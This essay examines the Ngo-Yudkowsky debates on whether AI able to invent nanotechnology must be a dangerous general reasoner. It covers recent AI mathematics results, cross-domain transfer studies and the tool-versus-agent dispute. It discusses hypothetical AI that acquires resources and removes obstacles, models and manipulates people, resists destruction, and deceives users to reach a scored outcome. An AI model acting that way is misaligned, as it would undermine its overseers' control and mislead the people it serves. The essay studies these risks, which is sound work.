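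The history is less tidy than either of them suggested. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, decades before Joseph Black measured latent heat and more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. But James Watt's far more efficient design came from careful measurements of steam. Tinkering was enough to produce a working engine, but good engines took measurement and theory. Ngo made a similar distinction when he said that people could get better spears and ploughs by tinkering but would never have got relativity that way. Whether nanotechnology is more like ploughs or relativity depends a good deal on how easy it is to try things.

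Yudkowsky thought of science as a mixture of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one. He compared the steps to Lego blocks that must all be available before anyone can assemble the whole. He therefore gave little credit to fluent scientific writing. He thought that "publication factories" rearrange scientific sentences with more sophistication than GPT-3, but that even large quantities of this do not add up to progress. Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own in debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky replied that a model could do this with points it had read on the Internet, without being able to do science, design nanotechnology or invent the handaxe.

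As Ngo noticed, this makes the view hard to test. If peer review is such a poor filter, a machine could publish well-reviewed papers without refuting Yudkowsky. The limits of shallow thinking had also begun to shift. In his September talks with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that GPT-4 might manage 27 × 18 but fail to find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18 metres. He didn't make that prediction because Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that the two tasks were close together.

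### What people did for AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict where its atoms will be once it has folded. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as they evolve. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century.

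People had therefore already taken every step on Yudkowsky's list. They had chosen the question and decided how to represent it, with a string of letters as the input and a set of coordinates as the output. They had also planned and performed the experiments that supplied the answers. DeepMind's system still had to solve an extremely hard problem, but people had already fully stated it.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaFold lacked machinery both for inventing the concepts needed to invent nanotechnology and for doing anything with them. He expected these concepts to be equations or other abstractions that nobody has yet thought of, though perhaps of familiar types.

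He had conceded in September that everything would look different if he were wrong about this. If building protein factories that build nanofactories posed no new kind of challenge beyond predicting how proteins fold, people could perhaps do it with an AlphaFold 3 that was as safe as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind has since released a system called AlphaFold 3, and other groups have built tools that propose new proteins, but people still choose what these tools are for.

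Ngo accepted most of the contrast but hoped that one narrow system could make up for another's shortage of simulations. Yudkowsky's reply about missing samples has a counterpart in information theory. Let T be the unknown facts about molecules, D the measurements that people have, and G the data from a generator trained on D. If G depends on T only through D, then

I(T; G) ≤ I(T; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. However much data the generator produces, the second system cannot learn more about molecules from it than the measurements contained.

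The inequality applies only if the generator has no other source of knowledge, and often it has one. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely from games it played against itself, because the rules of Go already determine which moves are good and the computer only had to work out their consequences. The laws of physics could play the same role for molecules, though this would take the computation already described. A narrow system might reduce that computation by learning to imitate a slow simulation after a few thousand runs, or it might choose the most informative experiment and so obtain new measurements. Yudkowsky's reply defeats the plan of stretching the same scarce data, but it is a much weaker objection to Ngo's broader expectation that people will find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems.

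### From theorems to experiments

In the September talks, Yudkowsky ranked intellectual tasks by how dangerous he thought a system good at them would be. Proving theorems came lowest, then analysing data that others had collected, then active science.

A computer can check a formal proof, so no human has to judge it. An AI that does science also has to model the real world, because it forms hypotheses about it. An active scientist designs experiments as well. In the notation S(R(x)), x is an experimental set-up, R(x) is the set of readings it leads to, and S is high when those readings would tell rival hypotheses apart. Designing an experiment is therefore a search for an input with particular consequences, even if the scientist wants only knowledge.

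An AI that only looks over results from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would not need to do this last part. Yudkowsky called such a system "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He warned that training might still produce an active scientist, if that were a simple internal solution, and he knew of no pivotal act that required only such a limited system. Theorem proving also involves goals, because human mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought an outer search procedure like AlphaZero's might direct that process without the system having to reflect on itself.

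Ngo thought these differences were matters of degree. Some physics is barely separable from mathematics, and a system might be able to reason a little about its effects on the world, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of such reasoning matters less than the facilities needed to do any of it. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. The comparison works for vaccines because a whole industry has to exist before anyone can make the first dose. It is less obvious that planning is all-or-nothing in this way. A chemistry student can plan a simple titration years before they can plan a research programme.

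### Whether shallow thinking could get there

Ngo offered two models of discovery. In one, a scientist actively pursues hypotheses and tests. In the other, progress depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern matching that has little to do with the insight's consequences in the world. If the second model is right, a system might produce these insights without doing much planning.

Yudkowsky replied that the first model was true and the second false. He said that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in nonrandom places, and that if intuition led them there, past success and failure had trained it. A person walks without planning each step, but only after falling over many times as a baby. Ngo granted that the first model probably fits human scientists better, but suggested that this might be because evolution hardly optimised people for science. For activities it optimised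 them for more, such as sport, he proposed the analogy of a coach and a player. The coach decides what to practise, while the player does nearly all the work by practising until their intuitions improve.

The analogy describes a possible division of labour between people and an AI, and Ngo had already argued that people will do whatever AIs cannot. Yudkowsky accepted something like this for the economy. He expected industries in which people did most of the work and an AI did one thing, though he thought the effects would be modest. In his view, a pivotal act has to be beyond unaided human power. A project might be beyond it because it needs an idea nobody can have, or because it needs ten million medium steps and nobody has the staff to carry them out. In the second case, people could contribute the few deep steps and leave the others to shallow machines.

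Yudkowsky took one version of this possibility seriously and could not absolutely rule it out. In that version, a system that arose from shallowness and remained shallow does science skilfully by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". He remarked that someone trying to name the next big surprise in 2014 might well have guessed self-driving cars instead of Go.

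Whether speed can replace depth in this way depends on how soon the system can recognise a good guess. Suppose, with invented figures, that a discovery takes ten steps in sequence, and that a shallow guess has one chance in 100,000 of being the right next step. A system that can check each step as it goes will need about a million guesses, which at Yudkowsky's rate takes less than two hours. If it can check only the finished chain, it will need about 10⁵⁰ guesses. A mathematician can often test a small claim before building on it, but in nanotechnology many of the checks would be experiments or very long simulations. "Deep" therefore seems to cover two difficulties, thinking of an idea and checking it, and an idea can present one without the other.

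### Karnofsky and Soares on research that matters

Soares defended a more detailed version of the premise in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that began in late 2022. Karnofsky (2023) summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and Soares reviewed the text. They discussed "needle-moving" alignment research, meaning work with enough novel insight to challenge an existing approach and carry a new one forward. Soares held that an AI cannot do such research without learning a good deal of goal-directed behaviour, including habits such as keeping options open, acquiring generally useful resources and removing obstacles.

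The test case is a deliberately mild and unrealistic training plan. Developers enlarge GPT-3 about a thousandfold and train it to predict text. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make it act exactly as a particular alignment researcher, Alice, would. At first the network improves by learning shallow facts, such as that Alice moves on to another neuron after she finishes examining one. To keep improving, it has to predict what she does in situations that have never arisen. For instance, she might have decoded every neuron in a network and now have to work out how they fit together.

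Soares thought the network might then learn the general habits Alice relies on, such as asking what the larger goal is and what stands in the way. Otherwise, he thought, it would wander aimlessly, making moves that individually look like research, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. He added that a researcher who keeps asking "What am I actually trying to do here?" may change the goal as well as the method.

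This goes well beyond what Yudkowsky told Ngo, because it describes what depth might consist of and how even imitation could lead to it. Karnofsky still disagreed. He could imagine a system doing alignment research of any quality while being dumb in many ways and not reflective enough to modify itself much. Soares was about 85 per cent confident in his overall view, which also included the claim that such a system would learn these habits well before it learned to avoid plainly dangerous acts. Karnofsky thought more detailed reflection might justify about 70 per cent.

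Neither Soares nor Karnofsky could point to much evidence for his view. Soares said his confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game, in which one player proposes a way for the trained system to go wrong and the other proposes training data that would have corrected it. He admitted that the players make everything up and would struggle to agree on whose proposals were more far-fetched. Karnofsky relied partly on his own sense of how creative work goes. A commenter on Karnofsky's post thought that letting go of wrong models is necessary but less central to research than Soares supposes. The commenter thought the slow part is finding useful partial models among an enormous number of possibilities. That work is closer to what a fast, shallow search might do.

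Another reader, reviewing the post later, thought neither side had a decisive case but leaned towards Soares on this point. The reviewer argued that even purely mental work involves planning how to think about a problem and reflecting on one's methods. This seems right about people, but it does not show that the planning has to extend to anything outside the problem.

Karnofsky suggested that Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by methods much like those of early 2023, and still silly in many important ways, became the main contributors to serious alignment papers while humanity was still around to read them. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors on work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, yet produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares doubted that the signal would be clear, because he thought much of the alignment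 work that gave others hope was obviously hopeless. Yudkowsky's low opinion of published science creates the same difficulty, since someone who thinks that most human research falls short of real science can discount nearly anything an AI produces.

### The forecasts after five years

In the later session of 2021, Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable science papers that were actually correct. His answer was still "largely 'nope'" for a GPT-5 with the same architecture as GPT-3 but more layers and more training. He was less certain about what people might manage in five years by using shallow methods in any way at all. If they succeeded, he would want to know whether the shallow patterns had added up to something deep.

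OpenAI released the actual GPT-5 in 2025. That October, an OpenAI manager announced that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that GPT-5 had only located existing research that the keeper of a list of such problems had missed. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast, but it isn't a clean test, because GPT-5 was more than GPT-3 with extra layers, and OpenAI had also trained it by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

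Both Ngo and Yudkowsky had expected AI to become good at mathematics early. Ngo had predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he thought it would need new techniques. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He said he would be astonished if keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics turned out to be harder than developing nanotechnology.

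Progress in mathematics since then has been rapid. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported that the model used no tools and that OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the contest. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model in February 2026 on ten research-level problems that required complete proofs in specialised fields.

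By August, OpenAI was announcing solutions to ten problems whose main result, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade. It put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In September, OpenAI claimed to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

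The largest body of evidence came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced a publishable claim for roughly one problem in eleven. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had expanded these evaluations because its models had saturated its existing mathematical benchmarks.

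The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI told reporters that most results came from a single agent answering a single prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The Navier–Stokes work instead used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

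Some of the mathematics contains errors. Within a day of publishing the results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it, and it revised fourteen more. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, quotes a company representative as saying that about half the results were published without full verification. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones.

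Even on a cautious reading, the model did far more than rearrange sentences, because a formal proof of an open problem is new and correct knowledge with or without peer review. It is less clear how many of the steps on Yudkowsky's list the model took. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI could have thought of them, and suggested that the model had decided what to ask. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this.

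It is less clear whether OpenAI's model invented new concepts. Some manuscripts are so badly written that specialists could not follow them, which makes it hard to tell a new idea from a very long combination of old ones. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, as a matter of open science. If those are mostly problems that experts think require a new concept, this would support Yudkowsky's view that there are rare deep steps that shallow search does not reach.

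The results in mathematics barely address the last item on his list, unfamiliar fields in which examples take too many resources to generate. A prover can make as many attempts as its owners will pay for, and Lean can check formal proofs without a laboratory. The results therefore show that AI can do work that people consider deep when that work is easy to check. They are much weaker evidence that AI could invent nanosystems, which would require learning from a few slow experiments.

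Reinforcement learning makes the results harder still to assign to one side. A system like GPT-3 learns by making the next word in existing text more probable. In reinforcement learning, the network makes its own attempts at a problem and developers reward the good ones. If y is a whole attempt, r(y) its reward and p_θ(y) the probability that a network with parameters θ produces it, the simplest method moves the parameters in the direction

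E[r(y) ∇ log p_θ(y)]

When r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, this raises the probability of everything the network wrote before reaching a correct answer, including the decision to drop a failing approach and try another. Text prediction teaches such moves only to the extent that people wrote them down. Members of OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that they had trained their model in this general way, and that towards the end they had extended its thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains.

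Yudkowsky can claim this as support. In September 2021 he doubted that more layers would suffice, because he thought training on text did not exercise deep enough problem-solving patterns. He had also observed that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as one can with DeepMind's game player MuZero. He expected the dangerous systems to have a setting of that kind, and adjustable thinking time, which can run to hours, is one.

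Ngo's side can point out that the olympiad model was still, in the words of OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, "a next-word prediction machine", and that it proved theorems without having to pursue anything outside mathematics. But Ngo had also said he would be "significantly less optimistic" in a world where language models could not learn to reason without first training in complex environments by reinforcement learning. The actual outcome lies between that world and the one he hoped for, because models first gained some ability to reason from predicting text, and training by reward then added much of their strength.

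## Whether skill at design carries over to other domains

The third premise is that the first trained systems capable of deep problem solving will have a general ability, one that works on people and on the systems themselves as well as on molecules. Yudkowsky supported this with an analogy about cars and an account of human evolution. Other researchers have since proved a theorem about what a general agent must know and tested whether training in one subject improves performance in others.

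### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky first gave the example of a driver of red cars that can also drive blue ones in the opening session of his debate with Ngo. He used it to explain why it is hard to build an AI that does one thing but not another when the two have more in common than people realise.

The analogy can mean three things. A system has a capability if it would succeed at a task given to it today. It is a small change away from the capability if a few alterations, such as brief extra training, would be enough. It is disposed to use the capability if it would take up the task unprompted. For example, a system that drives red cars has the capability to drive blue ones if it would already drive them well. If its camera misreads blue paint, it is a small change away, because training on some pictures of blue cars would fix the problem. In neither case is the system disposed to seek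 out blue cars.

Yudkowsky used the first two meanings interchangeably but distinguished them from the third. He accepted that developers might try to align a system so that it can drive blue cars but refuses to. He also said that a driver of red cars may never have driven a blue one, and that the danger arises if its thinking "happens to get pointed towards driving a blue car".

If an AI that designs nanosystems can already manipulate people, its operators' safety depends on its motives. If it is a small change away from that ability, they are safer, but only until someone makes the change or continued training does. Ngo thought an AI was very unlikely to stumble on something like a model of itself without strong pressure to do so. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing whether science strictly requires a self-model from whether a system good at science would be very close to having one. He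 thought training could easily close that gap by accident if a self-model were even slightly useful.

The analogy makes the premise look more plausible than it is. Paint doesn't affect how a car responds to the steering wheel, so R, the function from inputs to results, is the same for both cars. But R is different for people and molecules. A fairer comparison might be between driving a car and commanding a submarine. A driver who took command of a submarine would keep some habits of search, such as splitting a problem into parts or abandoning an approach that has failed, but would still have to learn about ballast and currents. Similarly, a strong planner could plan about people if it had a model of them, but it would first have to acquire that model.

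Yudkowsky's confidence that skills overlap came partly from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky argued that humans design cars although they have no "Car Design Cortex". GPT-3 later generalised more widely than even he had argued for, and with a simpler architecture. Ngo agreed that this counted against Hanson, but pointed out that GPT-3 could also reason a fair amount without being much of an agent. He suspected that people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists. He said that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that any sentient being can both see and hear.

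### Handaxes and nuclear power

Humans can build nuclear reactors, even though no human ancestor had more children because they could build one. Yudkowsky's explanation starts with early gains in intelligence, which he thought might have come from sexual selection on something like neatly chipped flint handaxes. At some point, competition with other humans became the strongest selection pressure, and it favoured those who could outwit their rivals. Outwitting people requires a model of how they think, and humans could also apply that model to themselves. In his account, this made humans reflective and their intelligence much more general. They were still living on the same savannah, and selection was still for reproduction. As far as Yudkowsky could see, our ancestors had not trained on a much wider range of environments than chimpanzees had.

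Ngo gave several reasons why AI training might turn out differently, including the genetic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, while a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between its cells. Even at one bit per connection, the genome is more than 10,000 times too small to specify them all. Parents therefore can't pass on what they know through their genes, and each child has to learn it again, which favours brains that are good at learning unfamiliar things. AI training lacks this pressure because developers can copy every parameter of a trained network into its successor. Yudkowsky called the point valid and said that a system trained without such a bottleneck might generalise more slowly.

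Ngo's other reasons concern what evolution rewarded. Humans evolved while struggling to survive in a harsh environment, and their social lives rewarded seeking power. He thought people want to take over the world mainly because this resembles taking over a tribe. Since evolution had hardly optimised people for science, he also expected an AI as good at science as Einstein to be much easier to build than one equally good at seizing power. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that anyone who doesn't know what science and seizing power have in common will overestimate how far science can go alone. His example was John von Neumann, who had thought about politics and utility functions as well as physics. Von Neumann is weak evidence about minds with a different history, though, because he had an ordinary human brain and upbringing.

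In their third session, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over why human competence survived the move from the savannah to modern life. Ngo thought it must have survived because people can reflect on their own goals or because the two environments are quite similar. Yudkowsky called this false. He said that the brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that a simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities. This would explain why training on a few hard tasks might produce something general. But nobody has isolated the pattern, so it is hard to say how much training on molecules alone would produce it.

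Another weakness of the evolutionary account is the direction of transfer. Humans competed with one another for a very long time and later turned out to be able to do engineering, but premise 3 needs skill at engineering to carry over to dealing with people. If a single core of general reasoning underlies both, the direction may not matter much for the search itself. But our ancestors learned to model people by dealing with them, and a system trained only on molecules would not have had that experience.

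### Beavers and chess engines

Yudkowsky raised a possible exception when he asked whether an AI might solve nanotechnology problems the way a beaver builds dams, with a set of specialised learning abilities and no general ability to learn across domains. Such an AI would be safe in some respects, though perhaps not all.

A beaver's skill is narrow. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that beavers would pile sticks over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water. This response helps them repair a leaking dam, but it is useless at a loudspeaker. An animal can thus build an effective structure without understanding why it works. But beavers' ancestors had an enormous number of attempts at building dams, and designers of nanosystems have no such history to learn from. Yudkowsky also observed that animals lack many things that would help them, such as claws of smelted iron, and he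 took this as a sign that specialised abilities apply to only a limited range of problems.

Ngo answered that some things that are difficult for evolution, such as spinning wheels, can be trivial for an engineer. He argued that humans could fill the gaps in a less general AI, which could then go further than any unaided animal. Chess engines support him to some extent, because no non-human animal plays chess, yet programs play it far better than people without modelling their opponents as people. Yudkowsky conceded that AIs beat humans at many tasks without any search general enough to attempt a takeover. When Ngo asked what separates a chess player from a coloniser of galaxies, Yudkowsky said that part of the answer is the ability to learn new domains.

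DeepMind used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. However, it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. A general training method therefore produced narrow systems. This is a fairly clear case of great skill that doesn't carry over, although the games are much easier to practise than nanotechnology.

Ngo's later account of generality partly supports the opposing view. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he told Daniel Filan that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised heuristics, but that long time horizons, varied environments or scarce data call for more than memory. Chess has none of these features. Inventing nanotechnology would involve long projects with little data, so by this standard it calls for a kind of generality that chess doesn't, though not necessarily one that extends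 to people.

### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This seems to support Yudkowsky's position, though it may not settle the matter.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and these probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent is a fixed rule that takes the history so far, together with a goal, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at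 least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an event has probability one half and an agent does half as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 101 and at most 0.01 when *n* is 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle very long sequences.

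In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a valve has a 3 in 10 chance of opening each time a robot pushes it. The robot can aim for the valve to open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or for it to open more than *k* times, and its first move must show which goal it has chosen. The first goal has a 38 per cent chance of success when *k* is 2 and a 65 per cent chance when *k* is 3, so a perfectly competent robot switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches 3. From that switch, an observer who has never seen the valve can estimate its probability of opening as 3/10.

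Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. Cifuentes also proved a version for deterministic agents that needs far fewer goals. But if the goals concern only what the agent observes, such as the readings on an instrument, the agent may achieve them perfectly without knowing what produces those observations.

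The theorem doesn't require the agent's world model to include people. The recovered probabilities cover the states of the task environment, and "general" means competent at many goals within that environment. If the states are arrangements of molecules in a sealed vessel, an agent could satisfy the theorem without having any information about the chemist outside. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says that models in general need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible events such as the permanent destruction of the agent. Such events are central to the worry about systems that protect themselves.

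The task could include people, as when machines must melt GPUs while the GPUs' owners resist. An agent competent at a wide range of goals in that task would have to encode how the owners tend to respond. The theorem therefore supports premise 3 for a system that plans the whole pivotal act, but gives it little support for a system that designs a tool for use in a vessel.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. They also cautioned that they had proved only that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. They suggested that simple tasks for a single agent might be enough to produce abilities that other theories trace to social life. If so, Ngo could not rely on the absence of social competition to keep an AI from becoming general. But a general agent that had developed alone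 would still lack a model of other people.

### What training in one subject does to others

Language models allow a more direct test, since researchers can train a model on mathematics and then test it in another domain. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains. The training method seemed to matter most, so they ran a controlled comparison.

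They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it only mathematical problems. One version learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for reaching the right answer. These are some of Huan and colleagues' scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
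| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved programming by about 11 points, which is real transfer. Imitation produced nearly the same mathematical ability but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. The gain in planning is harder to interpret. Both methods raised the planning score by more than 50 points without any training on planning, probably mostly by bringing out an ability the model already had.

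In a later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematical problems from Huan and colleagues' work. Both models got better at mathematics, but the effect on other tasks depended heavily on the starting model. On many of them, one model's score rose while the other's fell. The training also sometimes made a model forget skills.

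Cheng and colleagues proposed an explanation in terms of strategies. In an idealised version, training keeps the strategies that the training problems support most and removes the rest, without changing the relative proportions of those that remain. If S is the set that remains, M the set that works on a new task and π₀ the original probabilities, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

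π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Suppose that a model uses strategy A on half its attempts at a new kind of problem, B on 30 per cent and C on 20 per cent, and that training on mathematics eliminates C while leaving A and B in the same proportion to each other. The chance of success then rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent if only B works, but falls from 20 per cent to zero if only C works. Samples from the Qwen model partly fitted this pattern. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so training may bring out rare strategies as well as favour common ones.

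Other experiments also found transfer, but it was uneven. According to *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning in any of four domains raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 20 points, while its abilities in logic and puzzles responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reported that training on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29.1 per cent and geometry by 22.3 per cent. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8 per cent, even though the model remained poor at the games. In both studies, mathematics improved after training on something else, perhaps because the original models had already been trained on so much mathematics.

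Training a model on narrow questions does not reliably keep its abilities narrow. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model wrote its own answers and learned from a stronger teacher's guidance on them. Students improved at mathematics even when all the questions were about programming or science, because the teacher passed on abilities that the questions didn't require. Yet transfer can also fail between quite similar problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports tests on functions absent from training, with longer strings and more solutions to find. Success depended heavily on which strategies the training had encouraged.

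These results are inconsistent with both a single general ability and entirely separate skills for each domain. They also don't test the part of the premise that matters most for safety. None of the scores measures skill at manipulating people, and an improvement in algebra doesn't show what a system is disposed to do. Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training is a separate phenomenon.

All of these models had also learned from large amounts of general text before the experiments began. Yudkowsky had asked what would keep a powerful system from discovering that people exist. Little would keep a language model from discovering this, since people wrote its training text and much of the text is about them. The usual way of building AI therefore produces systems that know a great deal about people before they are good at engineering. In practice this favours premise 3, but for a different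 reason from the one Yudkowsky gave. He expected difficult technical work to make a system general, whereas developers have started with a general system and then improved its technical work.

### General and specialised models

General models have overtaken specialised ones in some fields. In 2024, DeepMind used two systems built for mathematics to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with a model it had not trained specifically for the contest. Specialised programs still lead in chess, and chemists still use AlphaFold or something like it to predict a protein's shape. A general model can also run such a program as a tool, which makes the comparison less clear.

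The fact that general models overtook specialized ones doesn't prove that generality is necessary. Developers can spread the cost of a general model over many uses, so they spend far more on it than anyone would on a system for one subject. The best evidence on what happens without general training comes from Hassid, Adi and Schwartz's *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026). They started with networks that had random parameters and had never read ordinary text, and trained them only on worked solutions. The data included about 3.2 million questions and answers for mathematics and about 2.6 million for programming.

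A network with 7 billion parameters scored 43 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, and one with 14 billion scored 51 per cent on a test of competitive programming. Counterparts that had first trained on general text scored 8 to 20 percentage points higher. Adding less than 0.1 per cent of the usual general training closed as much as 84 per cent of the remaining gap. For these subjects, then, general training is mostly a convenience, and a network could do without it and perform moderately worse.

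Yudkowsky's forecast is about what people will build first, so it holds even if general systems are merely more convenient than narrow ones. If general systems are cheaper and stronger, a hurried developer will use one even though a narrow system is possible. But this doesn't show that strong design requires general reasoning, and a developer willing to accept a weaker system might be able to use a narrow one.

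That alternative may not extend to nanotechnology. Hassid and colleagues' narrow networks learned from solutions written by general language models, so they copied work that a broad reasoner had already done. Nobody has millions of worked solutions for building a nanosystem, so a narrow designer would have to learn from physics and experiments, or from the output of a general system that could do the job itself.

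## Whether a system that only writes designs is safer

Even if the first system able to invent nanomachines turns out to be a general reasoner, its developers could restrict it to writing. It would produce a design, and people would study it before deciding whether to build it. The fourth premise is that the ability to invent nanomachines would be dangerous even then. People disagreed about this before the 2021 conversations, and an early version of the dispute concerned a charity recommendation.

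### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, did not recommend donating to the institute, later renamed MIRI. He objected, among other things, that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anybody, since it has no utility of its own to increase.

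In Karnofsky's account, agents and tools both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A would probably cause and which other actions would score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could choose either final step in most or all modern software. Some people had objected that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that D is fixed, and that if more data would help, the tool can recommend collecting it and explain why.

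Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) accepted that such a planner might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was simple. Karnofsky had sketched a program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best. Real planners can't try every action. It took about 30 years of research and computing to find a method that solves any position of Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, even though anyone can work out exactly what each move does. A machine would have to do original computer science and write its own programs to improve on such results.

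Reporting the answer in a form people can understand is a separate problem. The full explanation for a pawn move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein folds as predicted. Developers could make the planner choose plans that people will understand, but this could also go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine accurately reports that he will soon die of it. He kills himself in despair, which ends the disease at no cost. If developers score the planner only on how good the outcome is, it may tell the user something false that leads him to do the right thing.

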